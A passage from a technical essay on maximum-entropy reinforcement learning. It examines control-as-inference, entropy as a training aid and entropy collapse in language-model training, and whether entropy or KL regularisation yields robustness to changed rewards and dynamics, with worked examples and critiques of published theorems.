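Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, treats choosing an action as a problem of conditional probability. He adds to each step an imaginary event O, "this step was optimal", with probability

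P(O|s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ)

after subtracting a constant so that no reward is positive. The policy is the distribution of actions given that every step was optimal. In the two-action example, the rewards become 0 and −1, so the probabilities of O are 1 and 0.368. If both actions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the better one a probability of 1/1.368, or 0.731.

With random dynamics, the same calculation makes the agent reckless. In the earlier choice between a sure 4 and a bet that pays 10 or 0 at even odds, conditioning on O makes a win look almost certain, because a win is far more likely than a loss to count as optimal. At τ = 1 the bet has a value of log(½e¹⁰ + ½), about 9.31, and the agent takes it 99.5% of the time. Even against a sure 9, it would take the bet 57.6% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues criticised the older forecasting method for the same optimism about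 random outcomes.

Levine's remedy is to fix the dynamics and allow only the policy to adjust. Let q be the distribution over trajectories produced by a policy π under the true dynamics. The dynamics terms cancel in the divergence between q and the conditional distribution, which leaves, up to a constant,

KL(q‖P(·|O)) = log P(O) − E_q[Σ (r(s, a)/τ − log π(a|s))]

Minimising this divergence over π means maximising expected reward plus τ times policy entropy, which again gives the soft Bellman recursion. The agent now takes the bet 73.1% of the time when the alternative is a sure 4, and 1.8% of the time when it is a sure 9.

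In *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Eysenbach and Levine (2019) object that the corrected method maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood of success. They argue that if maximising the likelihood itself leads to bad decisions, it was probably the wrong goal. The correction also relies on a judgement about what the agent can control, and that judgement comes from outside probability theory.

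In this derivation τ sets how quickly the probability of O falls as reward falls. Nobody observes O, so data cannot determine this scale, and Levine notes that 1/τ can be absorbed into the reward. The approach allows the use of many approximate inference methods, but it does not predict how τ would change with more time or information. It also treats inference about success separately from learning how an unknown environment works. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) presents a modified version, K-learning, that addresses this learning problem. K-learning is related to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one model at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true.

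### Searching for an unknown goal

Eysenbach and Levine offer an account in which the agent is Bayesian and averages over its beliefs instead of preparing for the worst case. One of several possible goals is the right one, and goal i has probability p(i). The agent attempts one goal at a time until it succeeds. Their illustration is a doctor who tries treatments until the patient is cured. If the agent attempts goal i with probability π(i) each time, it needs 1/π(i) attempts on average when i is the right goal. It therefore minimises

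Σ p(i)/π(i)

Setting the derivative equal for all goals makes p(i)/π(i)² constant, so π(i) is proportional to √p(i). This is the softmax policy at τ = 1 for a reward of ½ log p(i).

To get 0.731 with two goals, the agent has to believe that the likelier goal is right with probability 0.881:

| Rule | Probability of attempting likelier goal | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always attempt the likelier goal | 1 | infinite |
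| Match the belief | 0.881 | 2 |
| Square root of the belief | 0.731 | 1.648 |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 2 |
| Start with the likelier goal and remember failures | 1, then 0 | 1.119 |

In the last row, the crucial assumption is that the agent forgets what it has tried, which is the only reason its policy is random. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and defend it for settings where failing at one task reveals nothing about which task is the true one. In their own model, though, a failed attempt rules a goal out, so an agent with any memory should not try that goal again.

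An experiment tested the result on ten problems with five possible goals. The agent learned from noisy rewards, and its policy converged to the one that minimises the expected number of attempts. The average reward for each option was ½ log p(i), so the test confirms the algebra but doesn't show that rewards in ordinary tasks have this form.

A larger prize for success doesn't change the agent's policy in this account, since the agent still wants to succeed in as few attempts as possible. The policy does depend on the number of attempts available. Suppose a forgetful agent with two possible goals has T attempts and wants the best chance of succeeding at least once. For T of 2 or more, the best odds of attempting goal 1 rather than goal 2 are (p(1)/p(2)) raised to the power 1/(T − 1). When p(1) = 0.881, the agent should attempt goal 1 every time for T = 1, 88.1% of the time for T = 2, 73.1%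 for T = 3 and 55.5% for T = 10. This agent therefore becomes more random when it has time for more attempts, unlike an agent with information costs, which becomes less random when it has more time to think.

### An aid to training

Practitioners usually add entropy for a more mundane reason, which is that it helps training to find a good policy. A two-action example shows one way this can work. Let the rewards differ by 1, let π be the probability of the better action, and let x be its log-odds, which training adjusts. The slope of the entropy-regularised objective is

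π(1 − π)(1 − τx)

Without entropy, the slope is close to zero whenever the policy is almost deterministic, even if it favours the wrong action. At π = 0.001 the slope is 0.001, and an entropy bonus with τ = 1 multiplies that slope by 7.9.

*Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization* (Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues, 2018) separated this effect from the benefit of collecting more varied data. The researchers trained agents in a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a lesser one in another, and computed the gradient exactly so that sampling could not affect the results. Without an entropy bonus, about 25% of random starting points led to the lesser reward, but none did when the researchers added a bonus and gradually reduced it.

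Ahmed and colleagues then directly varied the randomness of policies for simulated robots, and tested the trained policies with the randomness switched off. For the legged robots Hopper and Walker, the more random policies reached average final rewards 2 to 8 times those of the least random ones, and the best learning rate was up to ten times higher. For HalfCheetah, the final rewards were similar at every level of randomness. Eysenbach and Levine object that smoothing doesn't explain why solving the entropy-regularised problem should give a good solution to the original one. Reducing the entropy weight to zero during training largely meets this objection, because training then ends on the original problem.

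Recent work on language models focuses on entropy collapse, in which training makes a model's outputs too similar for it to discover better ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful outputs narrows the distribution. The model then produces fewer new successes, and further training narrows the distribution again.

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) shows when reinforcement lowers entropy. To a first approximation, entropy falls when the actions that do better than average are already more likely, and rises when they are unlikely. If the better of two actions starts with a probability of 0.1, training first raises the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 and then lowers it towards zero. A pretrained model's better answers are usually fairly likely before training begins, so its entropy tends to fall from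 the start.

In experiments by Petrenko and colleagues, runs whose entropy collapsed early scored much lower on test tasks. Runs that differed in entropy only in the final steps performed about equally well, which suggests that the benefit comes from randomness during training. Test accuracy also rose with the total entropy a run had accumulated, but this is weaker evidence because both quantities tend to grow as training goes on.

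An entropy bonus is only one way to keep a policy random. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits, which makes it harder to raise the probability of unlikely actions. Fixing such numerical faults was enough to reach state-of-the-art results on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate simulated apps (79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one). Their other methods adjust the advantages or the limits on each update. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds strong results both with and without explicit entropy bonuses. *PAEC* (2026) addresses the problem that a uniform bonus doesn't direct randomness to the parts of a response where it is useful. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) adds that entropy and KL terms can make training unstable and limit how far the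 reward improves.

If entropy is only an aid to training, keeping it in the final objective can do harm. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give an example with τ = 1. The agent picks two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state, where a second number from −0.1 to 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other earns −20. Any other first number leads to a bad state, where every second number earns −1. Without the entropy term, the best policy is to go to the good state and pick a number from −0.1 to 0.1. But all actions in the bad state earn the same reward, so the policy can choose uniformly among them and receive a larger entropy bonus. Ignoring a slight discount, the regularised value of the bad state is log 2 − 1, or −0.307, against log 0.2 + 1, or −0.609, for the good state. The optimal entropy-regularised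 policy therefore goes to the bad state 57.5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO, a standard algorithm that does not maximise entropy, at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better in Hopper, at balancing a two-link arm and at finding its way round a wall. When they modified soft actor-critic to ignore entropy wherever it greatly distorted the estimated values, it improved on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks. This improvement is better evidence of entropy's effect than the comparison with PPO, because soft actor-critic and PPO also differ in other ways.

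*Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines how robust trained controllers are to noisy observations in two chaotic systems. Increasing the entropy weight to an intermediate level improved robustness in both systems. Increasing it further continued to improve robustness in one system but reduced it in the other.

### Telling the accounts apart

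The table shows what each account predicts for an agent that now takes the better action 73.1% of the time:

| Account | What τ measures | If the stakes rise tenfold | With more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of information | Reward per nat | Over 99.99% | Less random if thinking gets cheaper |
| Fixed information capacity | Implied price of a nat | 73.1% | Less random as capacity grows |
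| Random utility | Spread of the noise | Over 99.99% if the noise is unchanged | Less random only if the noise shrinks |
| Control as inference | A scale the modeller chooses | Over 99.99% if τ is unchanged | No prediction |
| Unknown goal, no memory | How many attempts the agent expects to need or have | 73.1% | More random with more attempts |
| Aid to training | A training setting | Depends on tuning | Nearly 100% once τ has fallen to zero |

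More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent. If it randomises to protect itself against a changed reward, τ should depend on how far it thinks the reward could change. An experimenter could test this by making the stated rewards less reliable while keeping their average values, the time available and the cost of information the same. Only an agent guarding against errors in the reward would have a reason to become more random.

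## Whether the implied adversary can make rewards worse

Protection against reward changes is of little use if rewards can only increase. The adversary implied by a KL penalty lowers some rewards and raises others. A plain entropy bonus often produces the same policy, but with discrete actions its implied adversary can only raise rewards. Eysenbach and Levine derived their robustness result from the entropy bonus, and Brekelmans and colleagues replied that this choice leads to unsatisfying conclusions about what the policy can withstand.

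### A robust set with no reference policy

Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.1 concerns an agent with an entropy bonus at τ = 1 and episodes of T steps. It assumes that rewards are finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. The adversary subtracts Δ from the rewards, subject to

E_π[Σₜ log Σ exp(Δ(sₜ, a))] ≤ ε

where the inner sum runs over the actions and the outer sum over the steps. According to the theorem, there is a constant ε > 0 for which the policy's worst-case total reward equals its entropy-regularised objective. Eysenbach and Levine describe the allowed rewards as those that are not too much smaller than the original ones.

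For a single decision with ε = 0 and any temperature, the limit becomes

Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1

This is the inequality for the KL penalty without the reference probabilities. If the adversary does nothing, each of the n terms equals 1 and the sum is n, so the nominal reward violates the inequality when there are two or more actions. Satisfying it then requires every term to be below 1, so the adversary must raise every reward.

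The worst-case reward must equal the entropy-regularised objective for every policy, including those that take one action a almost every time. Such a policy has almost no entropy, so its worst-case reward is almost exactly r(a), and no allowed change can lower r(a). The same argument applies to every other action, and to the entropy behind sparsemax, which is also zero for a deterministic policy. It does not apply to a KL penalty, because always taking a incurs a penalty of τ log(1/π0(a)), so the worst case can fall below r(a).

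In the example with rewards 2 and 1 and τ = 1, the worst case against the softmax policy adds 0.313 to the better action's reward and 1.313 to the other's. Both rewards become 2.313, so the policy earns that amount. It earns only 1.731 under the nominal reward, so the supposed worst case is better for it than no change. This is possible because the guarantee does not cover the nominal reward.

Eysenbach and Levine knew at least part of this. They state in their introduction that entropy regularisation is not robust with respect to the reward used in training, and in an appendix they write every allowed reward as the nominal reward plus a nonnegative amount.

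### What the budget ε does

The theorem's positive ε might seem to solve the problem, since it gives the adversary some room to lower rewards. For a single decision, the limit with a budget is

τ log Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ ε

Reducing every Δ(a) by ε reduces the left side by ε, so the adversary has the same options as with a zero budget, plus a further cut of ε to every reward. With a zero budget, the earlier proof for the KL penalty works without π0 and gives the entropy-regularised objective as the worst case. With a budget of ε, the worst case is therefore

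Σ π(a) r(a) + τ H(π) − ε

The budget lowers this amount by exactly ε for every policy, so it has no effect on which policy is best.

Here is the worst case against the softmax policy in the example:

| Budget ε | Better action's reward | Other action's reward | Both rewards become | Is the nominal reward allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.313 | +1.313 | 2.313 | No |
| 0.313 | unchanged | +1.000 | 2.000 | No |
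| 0.693 | −0.380 | +0.620 | 1.620 | Yes |
| 1.500 | −1.187 | −0.187 | 0.813 | Yes |

The equality in Theorem 4.1 therefore requires ε = 0, although the theorem has ε > 0. Eysenbach and Levine's proof allows ε to be zero and replaces the constraint with a penalty whose Lagrange multiplier is 1. It leaves out the Lagrangian's −ε term. With ε = 0, the omission makes no difference and the proof works for every policy. With a positive ε, the adversary may be able to lower rewards, but the worst case is ε below the entropy-regularised objective.

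In *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Marco Jiralerspong and colleagues include the missing term and show that, for convex regularisers in general, a budget of ε adds exactly ε to the penalty.

The third row of the table is the KL case, where a budget of τ log n gives the same robust set as a KL penalty to the uniform policy. This is the smallest budget that allows the nominal reward. But the softmax policy is the best defence in all four rows, so one cannot tell from the policy whether its adversary can lower both rewards, one of them or neither.

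### The case for a reference policy

Brekelmans and colleagues argue that useful generalisation should include some cases where rewards fall, so they analyse the KL penalty instead, with reference probabilities that sum to one. The robust set then contains the nominal reward, and the adversary can lower rewards.

They also use the reference policy to explain Eysenbach and Levine's finding that increasing the temperature τ shrinks the robust set. Eysenbach and Levine described it as somewhat surprising that more weight on entropy should make a policy less robust. In the two-action example, an adversary that raises both rewards equally has to add at least τ log 2 to each, which is 0.069 at τ = 0.1 and 6.931 at τ = 10, so fewer rewards qualify at the higher temperature. When the reference probabilities are included, the set grows with τ, as one would expect.

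The two results are compatible because the guaranteed amounts differ. At τ = 10, the optimal value is 8.444 with the entropy bonus and 1.512 with the KL penalty. The entropy set is small because few rewards give this policy at least 8.444.

Brekelmans and colleagues are right that a guarantee is more useful when its reward set includes the nominal reward. A designer usually wants to know the worst outcome if the nominal reward is roughly correct, and a set that excludes that reward cannot be used to work this out. But Brekelmans and colleagues' choice of budget is a convention. Under it, the KL adversary cannot lower every reward in a state, so a designer who fears that kind of error would need a larger budget and have to accept a lower guarantee.

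### The gap grows with every step

In a sequence of decisions, the difference of τ log n arises at each step. If an agent has 4 actions at each of 100 steps and τ = 1, its entropy-regularised value is higher than its KL-regularised value by 100 log 4, or 138.6. When every reward is zero, the KL-regularised value is zero, which is what the agent will earn, but the entropy-regularised value is 138.6.

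Jiralerspong and colleagues examined this growth in tasks where an agent builds an object, such as a protein, one part at a time. A learned model scores the finished object. This score is a proxy reward, which approximates the property that chemists would measure in a laboratory. They split the possible error in the score among the construction steps. In their simplest example, an agent chooses once between two objects that both score 1. The robust set for the entropy bonus does not contain those scores at any temperature.

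Adding up the sets along a construction moves the combined set further from the proxy reward with each step. The guarantee for a long object therefore applies only if its true value is much higher than its score. Sets based on a KL penalty still include the proxy reward.

One proposed regulariser gives weight q to a KL penalty and 1 − q to an entropy bonus. With a uniform reference policy, its value exceeds the value under the KL penalty alone by (1 − q)τ log n per step, so q works like a budget. But in the accompanying algorithm, the reference policy is a softmax of the agent's value estimates, so q also affects behaviour.

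The test task was to design variants of green fluorescent protein, a chain of 237 amino acids. The average score of the best distinct designs was 2.44 with q = 0, 2.95 with q = 0.25 and 2.05 with q = 1, the pure KL penalty. The pure KL penalty did worst even though it has the most sensible robust set. However, the researchers graded the designs with the same proxy reward they used for training, so this result is not evidence against the robustness argument. A test of robustness would need the proteins' measured fluorescence.

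### When the constant changes behaviour

The constant stops being harmless when policies differ in how many steps they take or how many actions they have at each step. Here are three such choices at τ = 1:

| Situation | Choice | Entropy bonus | KL penalty to uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room has a single action worth 2, another has 30 actions worth 0 | Enter the room with 30 actions | 80.2% | 11.9% |
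| A sequence scores 10 now, and every sequence with ten more parts scores 0 (20 options per part) | Stop now | 2 in a billion | Over 99.99% |
| The agent can leave for 0 or take either of two paths that lose 0.5 per step and return to the same choice (γ = 0.99) | Leave | 4 in a billion | 59.3% |

In the first case, the room with 30 poor actions has an entropy-regularised value of log 30, or 3.40, which is higher than the 2 available in the other room. Zhang and colleagues' example of an agent that prefers a bad state works the same way.

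The second case is a small version of a problem that Jiralerspong and colleagues describe, in which worthless continuations are so numerous that together they outweigh the one good sequence. The researchers show that the probability of stopping at the best sequence falls exponentially with the number of parts the agent could still add.

In the third case, the agent gains 0.693 per step from the entropy available on the two paths and loses 0.5 by taking them, so it keeps walking almost indefinitely. The KL-regularised agent also wastes some steps, but it soon leaves.

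Eysenbach and Levine's ε is a budget for a whole episode, so it lowers every policy's value by the same amount and doesn't affect these choices. A budget for each step would affect them, because an agent could avoid some of the adversary's damage by finishing sooner. Jiralerspong and colleagues cite one alternative, which is to adjust the entropy weight according to the number of available actions.

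### What a uniform reference policy assumes

The KL penalty avoids these problems only with a suitable reference policy. A uniform one isn't neutral, because it depends on how someone has listed the actions. In the two-action example, adding an exact copy of the worse action gives the agent nothing new to do, but it lowers the better action's probability from 0.731 to 0.576 and the guaranteed reward from 1.620 to 1.453.

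The copy changes the robust set. If both copies must have the same reward, the limit on the adversary becomes

(1/3) exp(Δ₁/τ) + (2/3) exp(Δ₂/τ) ≤ 1

where Δ₁ applies to the better action and Δ₂ to the worse one. This is the limit for a reference policy that takes the worse action two thirds of the time. The adversary can now lower the better action's reward by up to 1.099 instead of 0.693, and the worse action's by only 0.405. Nobody has learned anything new about which reward is likely to be wrong. A reference policy that gives each copy a probability of 1/4 restores the original answer, but the designer has to know that the two actions are copies.

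For continuous actions, entropy uses probability densities, so whether the adversary can lower rewards depends on the units. Suppose a policy picks a steering angle uniformly from a range 0.1 units wide. Its density is 10, so the worst case for an entropy bonus lowers the reward by τ log 10. If the designer measures the angle in hundredths of that unit, the range is 10 wide and the density is 0.1, so the worst case raises the reward by τ log 10. A KL penalty uses the ratio of two densities in the same units, so the units cancel. The designer must still choose which variable a uniform policy is uniform over, since a policy that is uniform over speed is not uniform over kinetic energy.

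One of Eysenbach and Levine's worked examples has continuous actions between −10 and 10. The reward includes a penalty of (a − a*)² for departing from a preferred action a*. The adversary halves the weight on this penalty and shifts the preferred action by d. The integral that replaces Σ exp(Δ) gives the condition

d² + ½ log 2π ≤ ε/T

Eysenbach and Levine's version of the condition has an extra log 20 on the left, which appears to count the range of actions twice. Even without that term, the left side is at least 0.919, so a zero budget rules out the whole family of changes, including the one with no shift. Covering a shift of 1 requires a budget of 1.919 per step. They correctly conclude that the tolerated shift grows roughly with the square root of ε, but the agent's guaranteed reward falls by ε at the same time.

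### Sets that depend on the policy

Derman and colleagues match standard regularisers to reward sets in another way. For a KL penalty, translated to the notation used here, their adversary can choose any perturbation with

Δ(a) ≤ τ log(π(a)/π0(a))

for each action separately. For an entropy bonus, π0 is absent and the upper limit is τ log π(a), which is never positive, so this adversary cannot lower rewards either. The worst case is simply to take the maximum from every action, and the expected loss is then the regulariser.

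This equality is correct but not very informative, because the limit on the adversary already includes the penalty it is meant to explain. The same construction works for almost any penalty Ω(π). If the adversary may subtract up to Ω(π) from every reward, then in the worst case it subtracts exactly Ω(π). Setting Ω(π) = τ H(π) would even justify a penalty on randomness, and the resulting "robust" agent would be deterministic.

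A fixed set of reward perturbations cannot produce a penalty on entropy. For any one perturbation, the expected reduction in reward is linear in the action probabilities. The largest reduction over a fixed set is therefore a maximum of linear functions, which is always convex, whereas entropy is concave. For this reason, the result for convex regularisers in Jiralerspong and colleagues' paper and the KL inequality of Brekelmans and colleagues are both nontrivial.

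The fixed KL set is the union of the sets that Derman and colleagues' construction gives for all possible policies. Suppose the better action's reward falls by 0.5 and the other's rises by 1.1, with τ = 1 and a uniform reference. The fixed set includes this change, so every policy's guarantee covers it. In the policy-dependent construction, the change is in the set for a policy that takes the better action 83% of the time, but not in the set for the softmax policy, which takes it 73.1% of the time, or for a policy that takes it 90% of the time.

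Derman and colleagues say this dependence arises because standard regularisers apply to a whole policy rather than to separate state-action pairs. They also point out that it explains why their sa-rectangular sets for entropy lead to a random policy, even though fixed sa-rectangular sets never require one. The entropy sets can do this only because their limits change with the policy.

Eysenbach and Levine's set also depends on the policy, but this matters less. Their adversary has to meet its limit only on average over the states the agent visits, so it can concentrate its changes in the states that matter. They note that one can instead impose a limit of ε/T in every state. That smaller set is fixed in advance and gives the same worst-case total.

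### The experiment on four control tasks

Eysenbach and Levine tested their reward result on four continuous control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated environments. They compared soft actor-critic with a policy-gradient method that has no entropy bonus and with a version of fictitious play that used an adversarially chosen reward for each update, running each method five times. Soft actor-critic and the ordinary policy-gradient method both earned high nominal rewards, but only soft actor-critic did well under the worst-case reward.

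The worst-case reward in the experiment was r − log π, so each policy faced a different reward that depended on its own action probabilities. The expected value of this reward is the entropy-regularised objective at τ = 1. The experiment therefore scored all the algorithms on an entropy-regularised objective, although only one of them was designed to maximise one.

The score can also differ greatly between policies that behave almost identically. Suppose a robot has six motors, each with normally distributed noise, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the entropy by log 50 per motor per step. The worst-case score falls by about 23,500, even if the robot moves just as well.

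The temperatures do not match either. The researchers trained soft actor-critic with an entropy weight of 1/5, for which the worst-case reward is r − (1/5) log π, but the score they describe gives log π a weight of 1. The results show that soft actor-critic keeps its policies random while earning high rewards, but not how those policies would perform under a changed reward specified beforehand.

### Starting from a pessimistic reward

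An entropy bonus can protect against lower rewards if the designer first makes the nominal reward pessimistic. Subtracting τ log n from every reward is the simplest way, and it turns the entropy-regularised objective into the KL-regularised one. Eysenbach and Levine develop a more flexible method in their appendix. The designer lists the rewards r′ that the agent should be ready for, then looks for a training reward r* that satisfies

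Σ exp(r*(a) − r′(a)) ≤ 1

for every r′ on the list, taking τ = 1. Each listed reward is then an allowed increase over r*, so the entropy-regularised value is a valid lower bound on what the agent will earn under any of them.

For example, suppose the rewards for two actions are either 2 and 1 or 0 and 2. The best possible policy takes the first action a third of the time and guarantees an expected reward of 1.333. The best training reward under the method is −0.408 for the first action and 0.906 for the second. The softmax policy for that reward takes the first action 21.2% of the time and guarantees 1.212. Choosing each action half the time guarantees only 1, and so does always taking the second action, which has the higher minimum reward.

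Eysenbach and Levine tested their method on ten problems with five actions and five randomly drawn rewards. It reached 91% of the best possible worst-case reward on average. Choosing the action with the highest minimum reward reached 56%, and acting uniformly at random reached 60%. This is better evidence of reward robustness than the control experiment, because the set of rewards did not depend on the policies.

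However, most of the protection comes from choosing r*. Eysenbach and Levine also prove that every robust reward problem has the same solution as some entropy-regularised problem, but their proof starts from the robust policy π* and sets the training reward to log π*. They acknowledge that finding such a reward still requires robust optimisation. In problems as small as these, fictitious play finds the best robust policy directly.

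## Whether entropy protects against changed dynamics

The adversary implied by an entropy or KL term changes rewards. But a robot often fails because the world behaves differently from its simulator, for example when its load is heavier or something blocks its path. Eysenbach and Levine prove a guarantee for such changes and report experiments in which entropy helps. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yonatan Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy term can equal a worst case over dynamics.

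### A lower bound on the return

Eysenbach and Levine's Theorem 4.2 covers episodes of T steps with positive rewards, at τ = 1. To do well on a reward r under altered dynamics, the agent has to train on a different, pessimistic reward:

r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′|s, a)

Here H(s′|s, a) is the entropy of the next state. The logarithm makes low rewards count heavily, and the entropy term favours actions whose results are already random. Eysenbach and Levine expect such actions to be harder for an adversary to exploit.

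Let P be the training dynamics and P′ the altered ones. The robust set contains every P′ for which

E[Σₜ log Σ P(s′|sₜ, a)/P′(s′|sₜ, a)] ≤ ε

The inner sum runs over all actions and next states, and the expectation is over the states the agent visits in training. The ratio is large when P′ makes a normally likely transition rare. According to the theorem, there is a budget ε for which the entropy-regularised return on r is at least T exp(J) for every P′ in the set, where J is the entropy-regularised value of r̄ under the training dynamics. By Lemma 4.3, ε is T times the sum of the policy's average entropy and the average entropy of the adversary's dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine conclude that a higher temperature enlarges the robust set.

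The proof turns the change in dynamics into a change in reward. The return under P′ equals an average under P in which each episode has a weight, the product of its ratios P′/P. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms. Using this fact once for the weighted episodes and once for the rewards within an episode gives

log(return under P′) ≥ log T + E[(1/T) Σ log r] − E[Σ log(P/P′)]

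The last term is the adversary's gain. In each state, the average of log(P/P′) is at most the logarithm of the inner sum in the constraint, minus the entropies of the policy and the next state. This is the inequality from the reward game, applied to pairs of an action and a next state. Adding up the steps gives

log(return under P′) ≥ log T + J − ε

Eysenbach and Levine's bound omits the −ε, as does their reward theorem. The omission matters more here because the bound is an exponential. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at each of 10 steps whatever it does, and has two actions, each leading to either of two states with equal probability. Its return is 10 under any dynamics, or 16.9 with the entropy bonus. The published bound is 10 × 4¹⁰, over ten million. Lemma 4.3's budget is 10 log 4, and subtracting it in the exponent reduces the bound to exactly 10. Ashlag and colleagues keep the −ε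 in their version of the theorem.

The term E[Σ log(P/P′)] is the KL divergence between episodes under the two dynamics. If a designer limited that divergence directly, the first inequality would give a guarantee that does not involve policy entropy. Entropy appears only because the constraint adds up changes over all actions, including those the agent rarely takes. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their robust set differs from the usual KL sets and that entropy regularisation may not protect against changes within those sets.

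The pessimistic reward also makes the policy very random. It divides log r by the number of steps, T, but leaves the entropy bonus unscaled, so the effective temperature on log r is T. If an agent chooses between rewards of 2 and 1 at each of 100 steps, and its choices affect nothing else, the policy that maximises the theorem's objective takes the better action only 50.2% of the time.

### How large a shift the budget covers

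Eysenbach and Levine illustrate the robust set with a system whose states and actions lie between −10 and 10. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the next state by b. Ignoring the edges of the range, the constraint charges this change

½b² + ½ log 8π + log 20 = 4.61 + ½b²

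per step. The published constant comes to 5.65 because of slips in the arithmetic. No other dynamics have a lower charge than 4.61, so any smaller budget leaves the robust set empty.

The next table gives the shifts that different budgets cover for a uniform policy, which has the most entropy. The last column, which follows from the corrected bound, shows how much each step of the episode shrinks the guaranteed return relative to T times the geometric mean of the rewards in training.

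| Budget per step | Where it comes from | Largest shift covered | Guarantee multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | Policy entropy alone, the minimum in Lemma 4.3 | None (the set is empty) | – |
| 4.76 | Policy entropy plus the entropy of the altered dynamics | 0.55 | 0.71 per step |
| 5.11 | Chosen to cover a shift of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 per step |
| 5.99 | The most that Lemma 4.3's formula can give | 1.66 | 0.21 per step |

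Covering a shift of 1 therefore halves the guarantee at every step, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten steps. A less random policy does even worse. The budget of 5.99 is also the smallest that includes the training dynamics, so under the constraint a small shift with extra noise counts as a milder change than no change.

A shift without extra noise has a far larger penalty. If the expected next state is in the middle of the range, a shift of 1 with the original noise has a penalty of 13.5 per step, and allowing for it divides the guarantee by nearly 9,000 each time. The theorem is valid once it includes the −ε, but in this example it guarantees almost nothing over a long episode.

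### Tests on simulated robots

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments test whether an entropy bonus helps in practice when the environment changes after training. They do not test the bound, because the agents trained on ordinary rewards instead of r̄. The theorem also requires the next state to have finite entropy, whereas standard physics simulators are deterministic.

| Task | Change after training | Result |
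|---|---|---|
| Three walking or running robots | Different body masses | With a high τ, at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Three 3 cm blocks across the direct route | The entropy agent often went round; the ordinary agent almost always hit them |
| Pushing a puck to a goal | Puck displaced in a random direction after 20 steps | Only the agent with the highest τ coped with large displacements |
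| Pressing a button | Button appears to be in a different place | The entropy agent did better |
| Putting a peg in a hole | Hole moved to the worst position found | Only the entropy agent still succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm |

In the experiment with the blocks, Eysenbach and Levine used the same code for both agents but set the entropy coefficient τ to 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other, so entropy probably explains the difference in behaviour. The agent with the higher τ had learned many routes to the goal, some of which avoided the blocks.

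The comparison on masses is harder to interpret because the two rival methods, which train against an adversary who interferes with the agent's actions, use an older learning algorithm. Eysenbach and Levine gave them larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes made little difference except on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where one rival with a larger network became the best method for heavy bodies. The agents with a low τ are a better control because they share the newer algorithm.

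Entropy regularisation protected against changed dynamics only at high temperatures, as Eysenbach and Levine stress. In the test with displaced pucks, agents at every temperature did well when nothing moved the puck, so an ordinary evaluation would not have shown which were robust.

The peg task comes closest to a minimax test. A search program looked for each policy's worst hole position within the same range. Both agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time for small shifts, and neither could do the task beyond 2 cm. The entropy agent had the better worst case, but the experiment compared only two policies, so it doesn't show that this worst case was the best possible.

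Adding noise to an ordinary policy is a simpler way to make it random. In a navigation task, Eysenbach and Levine found that the noise helped the agent get round a new obstacle but also sent it into areas with a large penalty. The entropy-regularised agent behaved almost deterministically near those areas and more randomly once it had passed them.

### Why no entropy term can equal a worst case over dynamics

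Ashlag and colleagues ask whether an exact equality like the one for rewards could exist for dynamics. Let Ω(π, P) be any bonus or penalty that depends on the policy and the training dynamics but not on the reward. They prove that unless Ω is always zero, no robust set of dynamics satisfies

min over P′ of (return under P′) = (return under P) + Ω(π, P)

for every reward.

If every state and action has the same reward, a policy's return is the same under all dynamics. The minimum return over the dynamics therefore equals the ordinary return, so Ω must be zero for every policy.

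For example, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.9 has a discounted return of 10, whatever the adversary does. If the agent chooses uniformly at random between two actions, an entropy bonus with τ = 1 makes the supposed worst case 16.93. If it always takes the same action, a KL penalty to the uniform policy makes it 3.07. Subtracting a fixed budget does not fix this, because entropy varies between policies while the true worst case stays at 10.

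The theorem covers policy entropy, state entropy and any mixture of them. It means that an entropy-regularised policy's objective does not, in general, equal its worst-case return over any set of dynamics, though the policy may still do well under altered dynamics. This agrees with Derman and colleagues' finding that a regulariser for uncertain dynamics has to depend on the value function. It is also compatible with Eysenbach and Levine's bound, once that bound includes the −ε, since an inequality can hold where an equality fails.

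### Entropy and the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return in a given share of the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. The CVaR for the worst 10% is also the lowest expected return that can result from changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no probability is multiplied by more than ten.

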